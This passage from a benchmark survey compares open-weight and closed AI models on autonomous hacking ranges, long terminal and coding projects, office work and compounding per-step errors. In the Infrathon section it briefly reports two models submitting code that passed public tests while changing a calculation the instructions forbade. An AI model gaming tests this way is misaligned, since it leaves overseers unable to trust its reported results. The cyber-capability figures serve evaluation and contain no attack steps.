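K3 also did poorly on narrower work. In ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks, the model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading models achieved the most serious kind of attack on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and K3 did so on none. A model this far behind on single exploits would probably trail on attacks on a whole network too, even if it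 had no special difficulty with long tasks.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced hacking requests, so training examples collected from Claude's answers would include few on that subject. A model trained on them could do well on ordinary benchmarks and badly on hacking. If this is right, K3's weakness is specific to hacking and would not carry over to long software projects. The explanation fits the results of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro less well, because missing examples should also lower scores on narrow hacking tasks.

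The assessment was preliminary. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, and the way it hosted K3 limited the agencies to a few tests. The agencies switched off the American models' safeguards. This measures ability more fairly, but it doesn't show what the public could do with those models. The range had no defenders, and K3 was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the hardest range

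By the autumn, several models could complete The Last Ones, and the AI Security Institute had built harder ranges. On 8 December, the institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results on three of these ranges. K3.1 Pro is the first open model to reach the level of Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier in June 2026. The institute concluded that the gap between open and closed models had "broadly held".

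In *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, Faisal (2026) reports ten runs per model on the first range, which has 23 steps and basic security measures. K3.1 Pro succeeded in three runs and averaged 20 steps, while Mythos 5 succeeded in two and averaged 19. On a harder version, where the model starts outside the network, K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten runs and Mythos 5 not at all, although their average progress was similar. Neither model completed the third range, Zero Energy, in 12 attempts, so that range shows little about their relative ability.

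K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5. The institute did not test narrower skills such as exploit development this time, so the only short-test lag to compare with that gap comes from a general index, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Raschka put K3.1 Pro 52 days behind the frontier on that index when the model first became available.

| Open model | Shorter or general tests | Lag in months | Long cyber task | Lag in months |
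|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow cyber tasks | 4 | The Last Ones | nearly 7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow cyber tasks | 5 | The Last Ones | more than 7 |
| Kimi K3 | ECI | 4.4–5.3 | The Last Ones | 3–5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 1.7 | Three newer ranges | about 4.5 |

The lag is longer on the long task for three of the four models. The rows for GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro are the better evidence, because they compare a short hacking test with a long hacking task. K3.1 Pro's longer lag may reflect its training rather than the length of the task. Moonshot said it had deliberately reduced the model's offensive cyber ability before release, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Even so, K3.1 Pro refused none of the institute's tasks.

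With 10 to 12 attempts per range, the institute could not rule out modest differences between K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5. Both models used the same scaffold and tools, but the conditions differed slightly because Mythos 5 ran with its safeguards off and K3.1 Pro ran as Moonshot offers it to customers.

Zero Energy does separate K3.1 Pro from the current frontier. The range has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route for the model to find. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published a week earlier, reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes.

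OpenAI's models ran with their safeguards off, faced no security team, and got a head start from a mistake in the set-up. K3.1 Pro may not have had the same advantage, so the comparison may be slightly unfair. Still, a small advantage is unlikely to explain the difference between no successes and twelve out of twelve.

On a task this hard, a lag of a few months can separate a model that always fails from one that always succeeds, so that difference does not mean K3.1 Pro is many years behind or can never catch up. OpenAI's own models went from no successes to complete success between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. According to Faisal, the institute expects open models to match the abilities of today's closed frontier models during 2027.

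### Small models on graded tasks

The open models in the government tests are large, where their sizes are known. For models that fit on a laptop or a single graphics processor, the closest thing to a paired test is *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, May 2026), which tested 16 open models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters alongside GPT-5.

AgentFloor has 30 tasks in six grades of five, and each grade adds one new demand. The agent uses eight simple tools, for example to search records or check a constraint, on a small made-up database. The database does not change during a run, and the tasks do not depend on the internet. A run passes only if the final answer is right and the agent followed the required steps without forbidden behaviour, such as calling a tool that does not exist.

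Karmakar and Chatterjee chose Google's Gemma 4 26B for the main comparison because it had the best overall score among the open models. The last column of the table gives the best open model in each grade and covers more phrasings of each task than the two columns before it.

| Demand | Step limit | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 | Best open model, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions without tools | 1 | 100% | 80% | 100% |
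| One tool call | 2 | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| Two tool calls in sequence | 4 | 73% | 82% | 84% |
| Choosing the next step from a result | 6 | 53% | 51% | 59% |
| Combining sources that may conflict | 8 | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| Planning under lasting constraints | 10 | 0% | 10% | 16% |

Overall, both models passed about 60% of their runs, and a passed task cost about 0.2 cents with Gemma on a Mac and 3.3 cents with GPT-5. The tie is partly due to a scoring quirk. All nine of GPT-5's failures in the lowest grade were on one task, where it paraphrased the source in words the scoring program did not recognise. Without that task, GPT-5 would lead by only about three percentage points.

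In the middle three grades, GPT-5 and Gemma are never more than nine points apart, but there are too few runs to establish that they are equally good. GPT-5 has a statistically clear lead in only one grade, planning under lasting constraints, where the agent has to keep checking a set of conditions over 8 to 12 tool calls. The lead is 10 points, with an interval of 2 to 18.

This lead is weaker evidence of a frontier advantage than it appears. The interval reflects variation between runs and phrasings of the same five tasks, so it understates how much the result might change with five different tasks. Mistral's Ministral 3 8B, less than a third of Gemma's size, passed 16% of its runs in this grade, more than GPT-5 did, though as the best of 16 models it may have been lucky. Both GPT-5 and the small models failed the great majority of these tasks.

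GPT-5 and Gemma failed for different reasons. GPT-5 made some successful tool calls but stopped before finishing in 39% of its runs, and it hardly started in another 24%. Gemma used up its steps in 41% of its runs and called tools that do not exist in 36%. GPT-5's failures look more like a lack of persistence, and Gemma's more like poor control of its tools. This may be why the changes to prompts and limits that Karmakar and Chatterjee tried tended to help one model and not others.

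Size was a poor predictor of success among the open models. Ministral 3 8B beat the 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3 in every grade, and a 4-billion-parameter model had the best open-model result on combining sources. As a group, the open models' success fell most sharply between the grade that tests two calls in sequence and the grade that tests choosing the next step from a result, well before the hardest grade.

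None of AgentFloor's tasks would take a person hours. Its hardest grade allows ten steps, whereas a run on The Last Ones can use 100 million tokens. AgentFloor can show that small models begin to struggle as tasks become more connected, but not how they would do on a day's work.

GPT-5 was also nine months old when *AgentFloor* came out, and it is no longer a frontier model. Gemma therefore nearly tied a closed model from August 2025 on the easier grades. A current frontier model might pass many more of the planning tasks, which would make the gap in the hardest grade much larger than ten points.

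## How open and small models do on long software and research projects

Hacking is an unusual test of long tasks, partly because some developers deliberately weaken their models' hacking ability. In the 2026 tests of ordinary projects, the largest open models nearly match closed ones on office work and on some terminal and coding tasks. They fall well behind on most tests where the agent has to finish a whole program or piece of research. Most results for models of about 30 billion parameters come from web research, where the agent only has to find a short answer.

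### Projects at a command line

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 command-line projects, allowing 90 minutes for each. In many of the projects, the agent must repair a program that the researchers broke on purpose, such as one that finds extreme weather in climate data. In others, it must reproduce a published result or play a long game. A grading program scores each part of a project between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted average, and the project counts as solved if that average reaches 0.95. In the repair projects, most of the credit depends on hidden tests with harder inputs than the agent has seen.

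Grok 4.5, a closed model from xAI, solved 13 of the 46 projects. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 solved seven each, and the best open models, MiniMax M3, Kimi K2.7 Code and DeepSeek V4 Pro, solved three each. Each model had one attempt per project, so seven against three is weak evidence of a difference in ability. If the results were independent, two equally able models would differ by that much about 30% of the time, and by 13 to three only about 1% of the time. The results barely distinguish the weaker open models from the weaker closed ones. The open GLM-5.2 and the closed GPT-5.4 solved one project each, and ten of the 17 models did not get a perfect score on any project.

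Some features of the test may have lowered the open models' scores. The researchers set the difficulty by running DeepSeek V4 Pro repeatedly and adjusting the projects until they were challenging, which puts that model at a disadvantage. In addition, 79% of unsuccessful runs ended because they ran out of time, so a slow hosting service could make a model fail some projects.

In October, Li and colleagues fixed faulty projects, added 31 new ones and extended the time limit to three hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 15% on the first version to 42% on the second, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

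| Model | Weights | Projects solved, of 77 | Cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 37 | $397.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 32 | $67.60 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 17 | $32.09 |
| Hunyuan hy4 | Open | 15 | $3.71 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 15 | $37.31 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 12 | $18.83 |

Kimi K3 solved about half as many projects as GPT-5.6 Sol, at about half the cost per attempt. The cost per solved project was therefore similar, about $145 with K3 and $163 with Sol. Hy4 was far cheaper, at $19, and Astra was the most expensive, at $838. These figures use list prices and leave out the discounts many providers give for text a model has already processed, so actual bills could be lower.

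Most of OpenAI's lead comes from one kind of project. In 30 of the new projects, the agent gets six examples of a hidden program's behavior and must write a program that matches it in three unseen cases. Astra solved 24 of these and Sol 18, while no other model solved more than nine. On the remaining 47 projects, Sol solved 14 and Astra 13. K3 solved 17 projects in total, so it must have solved at least eight of those 47, which puts it much closer to OpenAI's models there.

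The models were even closer on average partial credit across the 47 projects: Sol scored 0.57, Astra 0.54 and DeepSeek V4 Flash 0.53. DeepSeek V4 Flash is an open model that costs about a seventh as much per project as Sol. But about 20 of the projects were not solved by any model, so those projects provide no evidence about which leading model is better at finishing the work.

The time limit also affected the ranking. Hy4 took 141 seconds per step, while MiniMax M3 took 23. With a limit of one hour instead of three, Hy4 would have dropped from a tie for fourth to ninth, and DeepSeek V4 Pro from eighth to 13th. Astra, the leading closed model, solved 34 of its 36 projects in the first hour, so a shorter limit would have made its lead over these open models look even larger.

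Neither version included a model from Anthropic, so the gap between open models and the best closed model could be larger than the measured gap to OpenAI's and xAI's models.

### Which coding tests still separate strong models

Amazon released Ergo, an open model built for long agent tasks, on 1 December 2026. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), of which 55 billion are active, according to TrustList's *Ergo launch*. Amazon (2026) compared it with seven other open models and five closed ones, including Anthropic's. The table gives scores for six of the 13 models, in percent or points out of 100. Some of the scores come from public leaderboards. GPT-5.5, from April, represents the previous generation of closed models.

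| Test | Ergo (open) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Inkling 2 Small (open) | GPT-5.5 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 71.2 | 71.3 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 70.0 | 73.3 | 45.6 | 47.3 | 68.5 | 69.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | 63.3 | 12.9 | 13.1 | 58.3 | 65.2 |
| AI SWE (private) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 51.3 | 55.3 | 80.8 | 85.3 |
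| FrontierML | 24.5 | 29.6 | 8.8 | 6.4 | 42.9 | 57.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.3 | 35.7 | 2.9 | 6.3 | 67.9 | 61.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 31.5 | 29.3 | 25.9 | 9.3 | 65.5 | 62.3 |
| ProgramBench | 23.5 | 24.1 | 12.2 | 10.1 | 54.8 | 68.8 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (private) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 44.9 | 60.1 |

K3.1 Pro and Ergo both beat Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, a public coding test, but this is weak evidence that open models match closed ones. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.5 by 38 points on Ultra Long Horizon but by only two on DeepSWE, so DeepSWE could also miss a similar gap between an open model and a closed one.

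The same check makes two other ties more convincing. K3.1 Pro matched or nearly matched Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and on AutomationBench-AA, a test of professional work. Both tests still separate strong models, since Astra beat GPT-5.5 by 45 points on the first and by 21 on the second. But no other open model came close on Terminal-Bench, where Ergo was 17 points behind K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 scored 36.9. Both tests are public, so developers could have trained their models on similar tasks.

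On the other six tests, the best open model trailed Opus 5.5 by 20 to 45 points. The gap was large in research as well as software. On FrontierML, a machine learning test, and Terminal-Bench Science, the best open score was only about half the best closed score. But the best open model beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous model, on all six. Its narrowest win was on FrontierSWE v2, where Ergo led Opus 4.8 by 0.3 points. The best open models have thus passed the previous generation of closed models, which is consistent with following the frontier at a delay.

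AI SWE and Ultra Long Horizon both come from Amazon and include the same models, so comparing them gives some idea of how the gap changes with task length. Opus 5.5's odds of success were 3.1 times Ergo's on AI SWE and 5.8 times Ergo's on Ultra Long Horizon. They were 4.1 times K3.1 Pro's on AI SWE and 10 times K3.1 Pro's on Ultra Long Horizon. The closed model's advantage therefore roughly doubled on the longer test, although the tests may also differ in subject and in how strictly Amazon scores them.

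Amazon drew its private tests from its own businesses and kept them out of Ergo's training data. Ergo beat K3.1 Pro on all three of these tests, but on only one of the nine public ones. Training towards public tests may have raised K3.1 Pro's scores on them, or Ergo's training may suit Amazon's kind of work. Neither explains Opus 5.5's 20-point lead over Ergo on AI SWE, and Amazon had little reason to exaggerate a competitor's lead.

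Ergo's main advantage is its price. It took an average of 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per AI SWE task. Amazon says this is about 3.5 times as fast as Opus 5.5 and a tenth of the cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Dividing the cost by the pass rate gives about $2.20 per successful task for Ergo and $16.50 for Opus 5.5. The saving is smaller if someone has to check every result, because Ergo fails more than twice as often as Opus 5.5. Missing a failure could easily cost more than the roughly $14 that Ergo saves per success.

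### What users get done

Agent Arena uses real users' tasks, so developers can't prepare for specific questions. K3.1 Pro came 13th. Ergo ranks 32nd overall and fourth among open models, four index points above Inkling 2 Small, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026).

K3.1 Pro runs shell commands more reliably than Kimi K3 and pleases users more, but its detailed results give little sign that it finishes more of their tasks. Its score for running shell commands reliably is +7.9%, compared with −4.5% for Kimi K3, 凤凰网 reports. The balance of users' praise over complaints also improved, from 1.3% to 7.7%, but the score for tasks that users explicitly confirmed as finished rose only from 3.8% to 3.9%.

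### Runs of 12 and 24 hours

The longest runs come from *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Its 25 tasks require an agent to improve AI infrastructure, the software that trains and runs AI models. Eleven tasks involve single calculations and have a 12-hour limit. The other 14 involve larger components or whole systems and have a 24-hour limit. In one, the agent must find which parts of a language model's stored context matter least, so that the model can discard them.

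The agent may submit several versions of its work. An AI reviewer checks that each version follows the rules, and then a separate program runs private tests on it. The best valid score counts. If an agent tries to stop early, the scaffold prompts it to keep working, so every model uses its full time.

Hu and colleagues ranked the six models on each task. The models' scores add up to 300, which is consistent with first place earning 100 points and each lower place earning 20 fewer. The average places in the table assume that scale.

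| Model | Weights | Mean rank score | Average place, of six | Tasks won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 91.2 | 1.4 | 17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 75.2 | 2.2 | 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed | 54.4 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | Open | 40.8 | 4.0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 30.4 | 4.5 | 0 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Open | 8.0 | 5.6 | 0 |

All three closed models finished above all three open ones. But the open models were "Flash" versions, which developers usually offer as fast, cheap alternatives to their largest models. The test compared cheap open models with expensive closed ones and did not include a model like K3.1 Pro. The scaffold may also have helped the closed models. Opus 5.5 ran in Anthropic's own Claude Code, while the other five, including the open models, ran in OpenAI's Codex.

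Ranks don't show how large the differences were. Qwen won only one task, which involved serving many agents at once, and it beat Opus 5.5 there by about 2%. The gap between open models was sometimes much larger. On one calculation task, Qwen's code ran two and a half times as fast as GLM's.

The open models did not drop in the ranking as the runs went on. Astra led after a quarter of the time, Opus 5.5 had overtaken it by the halfway point, and the order of all six models then stayed the same. Open models could also recover after a long stall. On a video compression task, Qwen's best score stayed at 6.05 for almost seven hours and then rose to 8.58.

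Open and closed models made some of the same mistakes. Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek both submitted code that passed the public tests but changed a calculation in a way the instructions did not allow. Qwen tried to compare 20 versions of its code but ran the same stored copy each time. It later found the error and repeated the comparison. Agents can waste hours this way, but these few examples are not enough to tell whether open models do so more often.

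A large open model may do better at this kind of work. Moonshot gave several models up to 24 hours to work on four tasks in speeding up code for graphics processors. Kimi K3 performed about as well as Claude Fable 5 and much better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot chose the tasks, and it built two of the techniques they cover into K3, so the result probably overstates K3's ability.

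Late in K3's development, Moonshot also used an early version of the model for most of its own work of this kind. That is a better sign that the model is useful in practice, though it doesn't show how a closed model would have done on the same work.

### Office work and Kimi K3's cost

The best result for an open model comes from AA-Briefcase, a private test of office work that Artificial Analysis published in July 2026. The agent receives a realistic assignment, has to find the relevant information in a large collection of files, and produces a document such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. The overall score combines correctness, quality of analysis and presentation on an Elo scale, the rating system used in chess.

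Kimi K3 came second with 1543 points, behind Claude Fable 5 with 1574. On the usual Elo scale, a 31-point lead means Fable 5 would win about 54% of direct comparisons. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1501 and Opus 4.8 scored 1347. K3 met 51% of the test's specific requirements and Fable 5 met 56%. K3 was slightly ahead of Fable 5 on analysis (1754 to 1744) but weaker on presentation.

The questions are private, so K3's score is unlikely to come from memorised answers. The test can also measure improvement between models, since Kimi K2.6, released three months before K3, scored only 816. K3's near tie with the leader is therefore better evidence of parity than a tie on DeepSWE.

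| Measure per task | Kimi K3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10.57 | more than Opus 4.8 |
| Time | 56.4 minutes | about 2.5 times as long as Fable 5 |
| Turns | 83 | 67 for Fable 5, 50 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Output tokens | 120,000 | 42,000 for Kimi K2.6 |

K3 took about a quarter more turns than Fable 5 to reach this level, but about two and a half times as long, so each turn took about twice as long. This was partly because Artificial Analysis ran K3 on Moonshot's own service, which was slow. A faster host could shorten the time without any change to the model. K3's work was better than K2.6's, but it cost about ten times as much per task.

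K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Briefcase, but on the second version of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench it solved 17 projects and Sol solved 32. Length may explain part of the reversal, since K3 made about 171 calls per terminal project, roughly twice the number of turns it took on an AA-Briefcase office task. The scoring also differs, because a good report with some mistakes still earns points on AA-Briefcase, while a terminal project that earns 90% of the available credit counts as unsolved. K3 may also be better suited to office work than to programming at a terminal.

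The best open model has fallen further behind the leader since K3's near tie. On version 1.1 of the test, Opus 5.5 leads with 1797 points, while the newer K3.1 Pro has 1672 and Ergo 1615, according to the leaderboard figures in Amazon's table. The gap between the leader and the best open model grew from 31 points to 125, and at that gap Opus 5.5 would win about two in three comparisons with K3.1 Pro. Opus 4.8's score changed by only 26 points between versions, so the new scale probably explains little of the increase. On office work, the best open model therefore trails Anthropic's models but is still about 100 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's recent flagships.

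### Smaller models

Inkling 2 Small uses 17 billion parameters per token, about a sixth as many as K3.1 Pro. In Amazon's comparison, it trailed K3.1 Pro by 11 points on DeepSWE and by 50 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The DeepSWE gap alone would greatly understate K3.1 Pro's lead on terminal tasks.

Inkling 2 Small compares much better with the closed frontier of April. It scored within four points of GPT-5.5 on eight of the nine tests in the table and was far ahead on the ninth, FrontierSWE v2. These results show no sign that the smaller model has an extra weakness on longer work. The evidence is limited, though, because both models scored under 14% on five of the eight tests where they were close. At that level, a gap of a few points can be a large relative difference. On Terminal-Bench Science, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, more than twice Inkling 2 Small's 2.9%.

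Several teams have trained much smaller agents for web research. BrowseComp tests agents on questions with short answers that they can find only by browsing persistently and combining information from several pages. *SearchArt* (2026) lists scores for three agents with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active: 57.4% for RedSearcher, 61.5% for LongSeeker and 67.9% for MiroThinker-1.7. An older agent of the same size, Tongyi DeepResearch, scored 43.4%, and the closed model Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.9%, according to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026). Gemini's odds of success were about 2.9 times MiroThinker's. The ratio between Opus 5.5 and Ergo on AI SWE was similar, at 3.1, even though Ergo has nearly 40 times as many parameters as MiroThinker.

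The differences between small agents of the same size must come mostly from training and scaffolds. *IterSynth* (2026) collects results with an even wider range, including a score of 18.3% for ReSum, another agent with 30 billion parameters. *SearchArt*'s training raised a 27-billion-parameter model's score on the Chinese version of BrowseComp by 12.3 points, to about 74%. It also improved the model's results on a test of full research reports by 18%, so the training helped with more than finding short answers.

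Training helped an even smaller model much less. *CAFE* (2026) reports results for Qwen2.5-7B on BrowseComp-Plus, which replaces the live web with a fixed collection of documents. The model answered 4.4% of the questions correctly before training and 7.7% after the full procedure. Its low score may be due to its age as much as its size, since Qwen2.5 dates from 2024. Scores this low also make it hard to tell which training method works best.

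Web research may suit small agents unusually well. The model can look facts up, so it needs to store less knowledge in its parameters. A failed search only wastes time, whereas a bad edit in a software project can break finished work. BrowseComp grades only the final answer, so an agent can take many wrong turns and still get full marks. MiroThinker's 68% is therefore good evidence that a model with 3 billion active parameters can keep up a long search, but weak evidence that it could build or repair a large program.

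## Why small differences per step become large ones over a long task

When one failed step can fail the whole task, as a bad edit can in a software project, a slightly less reliable model falls further behind with each added step. The difference may be too small to detect in a short test.

### The compounding formula

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p. Suppose also that p never changes, that the result of one step doesn't affect the next, and that the model never repairs a mistake. It then gets two steps right with probability p × p, and n steps with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ = 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the length at which the model has an even chance of success:

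n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

On a test of 100 one-step questions, the 99% model would make one mistake on average and get a perfect score 37% of the time. Such a test often wouldn't distinguish it from the 99.9% model, which can finish tasks ten times as long.

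When p, the chance of getting each step right, is close to one, the task length a model can finish half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues from this formula that slowing progress on short tests can hide rapid growth in the length of task a model can finish.

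Compounding errors don't by themselves increase the number of months an open model lags behind the frontier. Suppose the frontier's error rate per step halves every 3.6 months, and an open model's error rate is twice the frontier's. The frontier had the open model's error rate 3.6 months ago, when the longest tasks it could complete half the time were as long as the open model's are now. The open model is therefore 3.6 months behind on both single steps and long tasks, even if the difference in scores is far larger on the long tasks. So compounding alone can't explain why GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged by more months on the AI Security Institute's long hacking task than on its short ones.

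### Six dependent segments in a terminal

*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) presents 105 command-line tasks, nearly all with six segments. The agent receives one segment at a time in the same terminal session, and each segment builds on the results of earlier ones. In one task, the agent builds a VPN plugin, makes it work with a different version of the program that loads it, packages it, and finally moves everything to another directory without breaking any earlier result. Every segment has at least one step where the usual method fails in that software, so the agent has to read the output and try another method.

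When the agent marks a segment as finished, a program checks the work, and the run ends at the first failure. A segment's conditional pass rate is the share of runs that pass it, out of those that reach it. The geometric mean of this rate across the six segments was 0.88 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.74 for the open model GLM-5.3-Flash. Raising these means to the sixth power gives 46% and 16%. The observed shares of runs that passed all six segments were 47% and 16%.

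This close match follows from arithmetic and doesn't test the formula. Multiplying the six conditional rates gives the share of runs that pass every segment, and the sixth power of their geometric mean is the same product. The numbers would match just as well if a model always passed the first five segments and usually failed the last. Still, a gap of 14 percentage points per segment became a nearly threefold difference in finished tasks. With twice as many segments at the same rates, the difference would be eightfold.

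How far the runs got before failing is a better check. The predictions in the table treat every task as having six segments, so if a model passes each segment at the same rate, that rate is the sixth root of its completion rate. It can then be used to calculate the average share of segments a run should pass.

| Model | Weights | Tasks completed | Implied rate per segment | Segments passed, predicted | Segments passed, observed |
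|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Closed | 47% | 88% | 66% | 70% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed | 44% | 87% | 64% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Open | 40% | 86% | 61% | 64% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | Open | 30% | 82% | 53% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | 20% | 76% | 43% | 43% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Open | 17% | 74% | 40% | 38% |

The constant rate predicts the progress of all six models to within about five points. The three best models got slightly further than predicted, which suggests they failed more often in later segments than in earlier ones.

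Open and closed models are mixed in this ranking. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came within seven points of Sonnet 5.5 and completed twice as many tasks as GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheap closed model. The comparison leaves out the strongest closed models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't measure the gap between open models and the frontier.

Many other terminal tests involve little compounding. Huang and colleagues define a task's depth as the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read one output before it can choose the next command. They estimated depth by telling two models how many turns they had and finding the smallest limit at which either model passed. Three turns or fewer were enough for 94% of 296 machine-written tasks from four existing collections, and for 89% of the 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, an earlier version of the benchmark on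 which Kimi K3.1 Pro nearly tied with Opus 5.5. Often the model wrote a single script without reading any output first. The median depth of the new tasks is 40 turns. A good score on a shallow test is therefore weak evidence that a model can complete a long chain of dependent steps.

### A task that tests execution alone

An agent can fail a terminal task because of a bad plan, missing knowledge, or a slip in carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which only slips are possible. The model gets all the knowledge it needs in a dictionary that pairs each of 100 common five-letter words with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, it receives a word, which determines the number it must look up and add to a running total, so it doesn't have to plan.

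One experiment had models look up numbers and keep a running total over many turns, without reasoning before they answered. It tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but the larger models kept the total correct for many more turns. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, it would have had a 50% chance of completing about 69. The models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding them as separate tasks, so the difficulty was keeping track of the total while doing both.

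To learn why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the record had no errors, any remaining loss came from the length of the text. This loss shrank with model size, and open models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect. But the more errors the record contained, the more new errors the models made, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger size did not prevent this. Pretraining may be the cause, because it teaches a model to continue a text in the way it began, so a model given a record full of errors tends to add more.

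Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to favor the right answer over the most likely continuation. They may also have worked out each turn from scratch, because the record did not include their earlier reasoning. For models that did not reason first, showing only the most recent turns also reduced the effect. Asking models to check their earlier totals did not reliably help.

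A second experiment measured how many numbers a model could add in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, could add over 100. The last column of the table shows each result as an error rate, calculated with the compounding formula.

| Model (2025) | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy | Implied errors per 10,000 steps |
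|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 5.2 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 19 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by less than 0.2 percentage points per step, yet GPT-5 could complete 18 times as many steps.

Some of these results no longer hold for newer models. Current agents usually reason between steps, so the limits of 15 turns and six numbers no longer apply to them. On the terminal tasks of Huang and colleagues, successful runs by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 53 turns. GPT-5's large lead over its rivals is also a result from 2025.

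It is less clear whether current agents' errors still lead to more errors. In software engineering runs, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that 40.4% of the steps right after a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0% of those after a correct step. For agents operating a computer, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that task difficulty may explain part of such patterns, since a hard stretch of work produces several errors in a row even if none causes the next. Besides staying in the record, a mistake in a real project changes the files that later steps depend on, and fresh reasoning doesn't undo that. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) followed up the original experiments in October, but on the same Qwen3 models, so it doesn't show how the largest current models behave.

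### Errors that agents repair and errors that bunch together

The formula treats every mistake as fatal. If a model repairs a share r of its errors, its effective error rate per step is (1 − p) × (1 − r). A model that errs on 1% of its steps and repairs 90% of those errors has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 693 steps, the same as a model that errs on 0.1% and repairs none. Tests of single questions don't measure r, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in how long a task they can complete.

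Small models repair few of their errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) used a stronger model to find Qwen3-8B's mistakes on two multi-turn tool-use tests. Qwen3-8B made at least one mistake in 79% of its runs on one test and 96% on the other, and later recovered from only about 19% of its wrong steps. For a model that makes errors on 1% of steps, recovering from 19% of them would increase the task length it can complete half the time from 69 steps to about 85.

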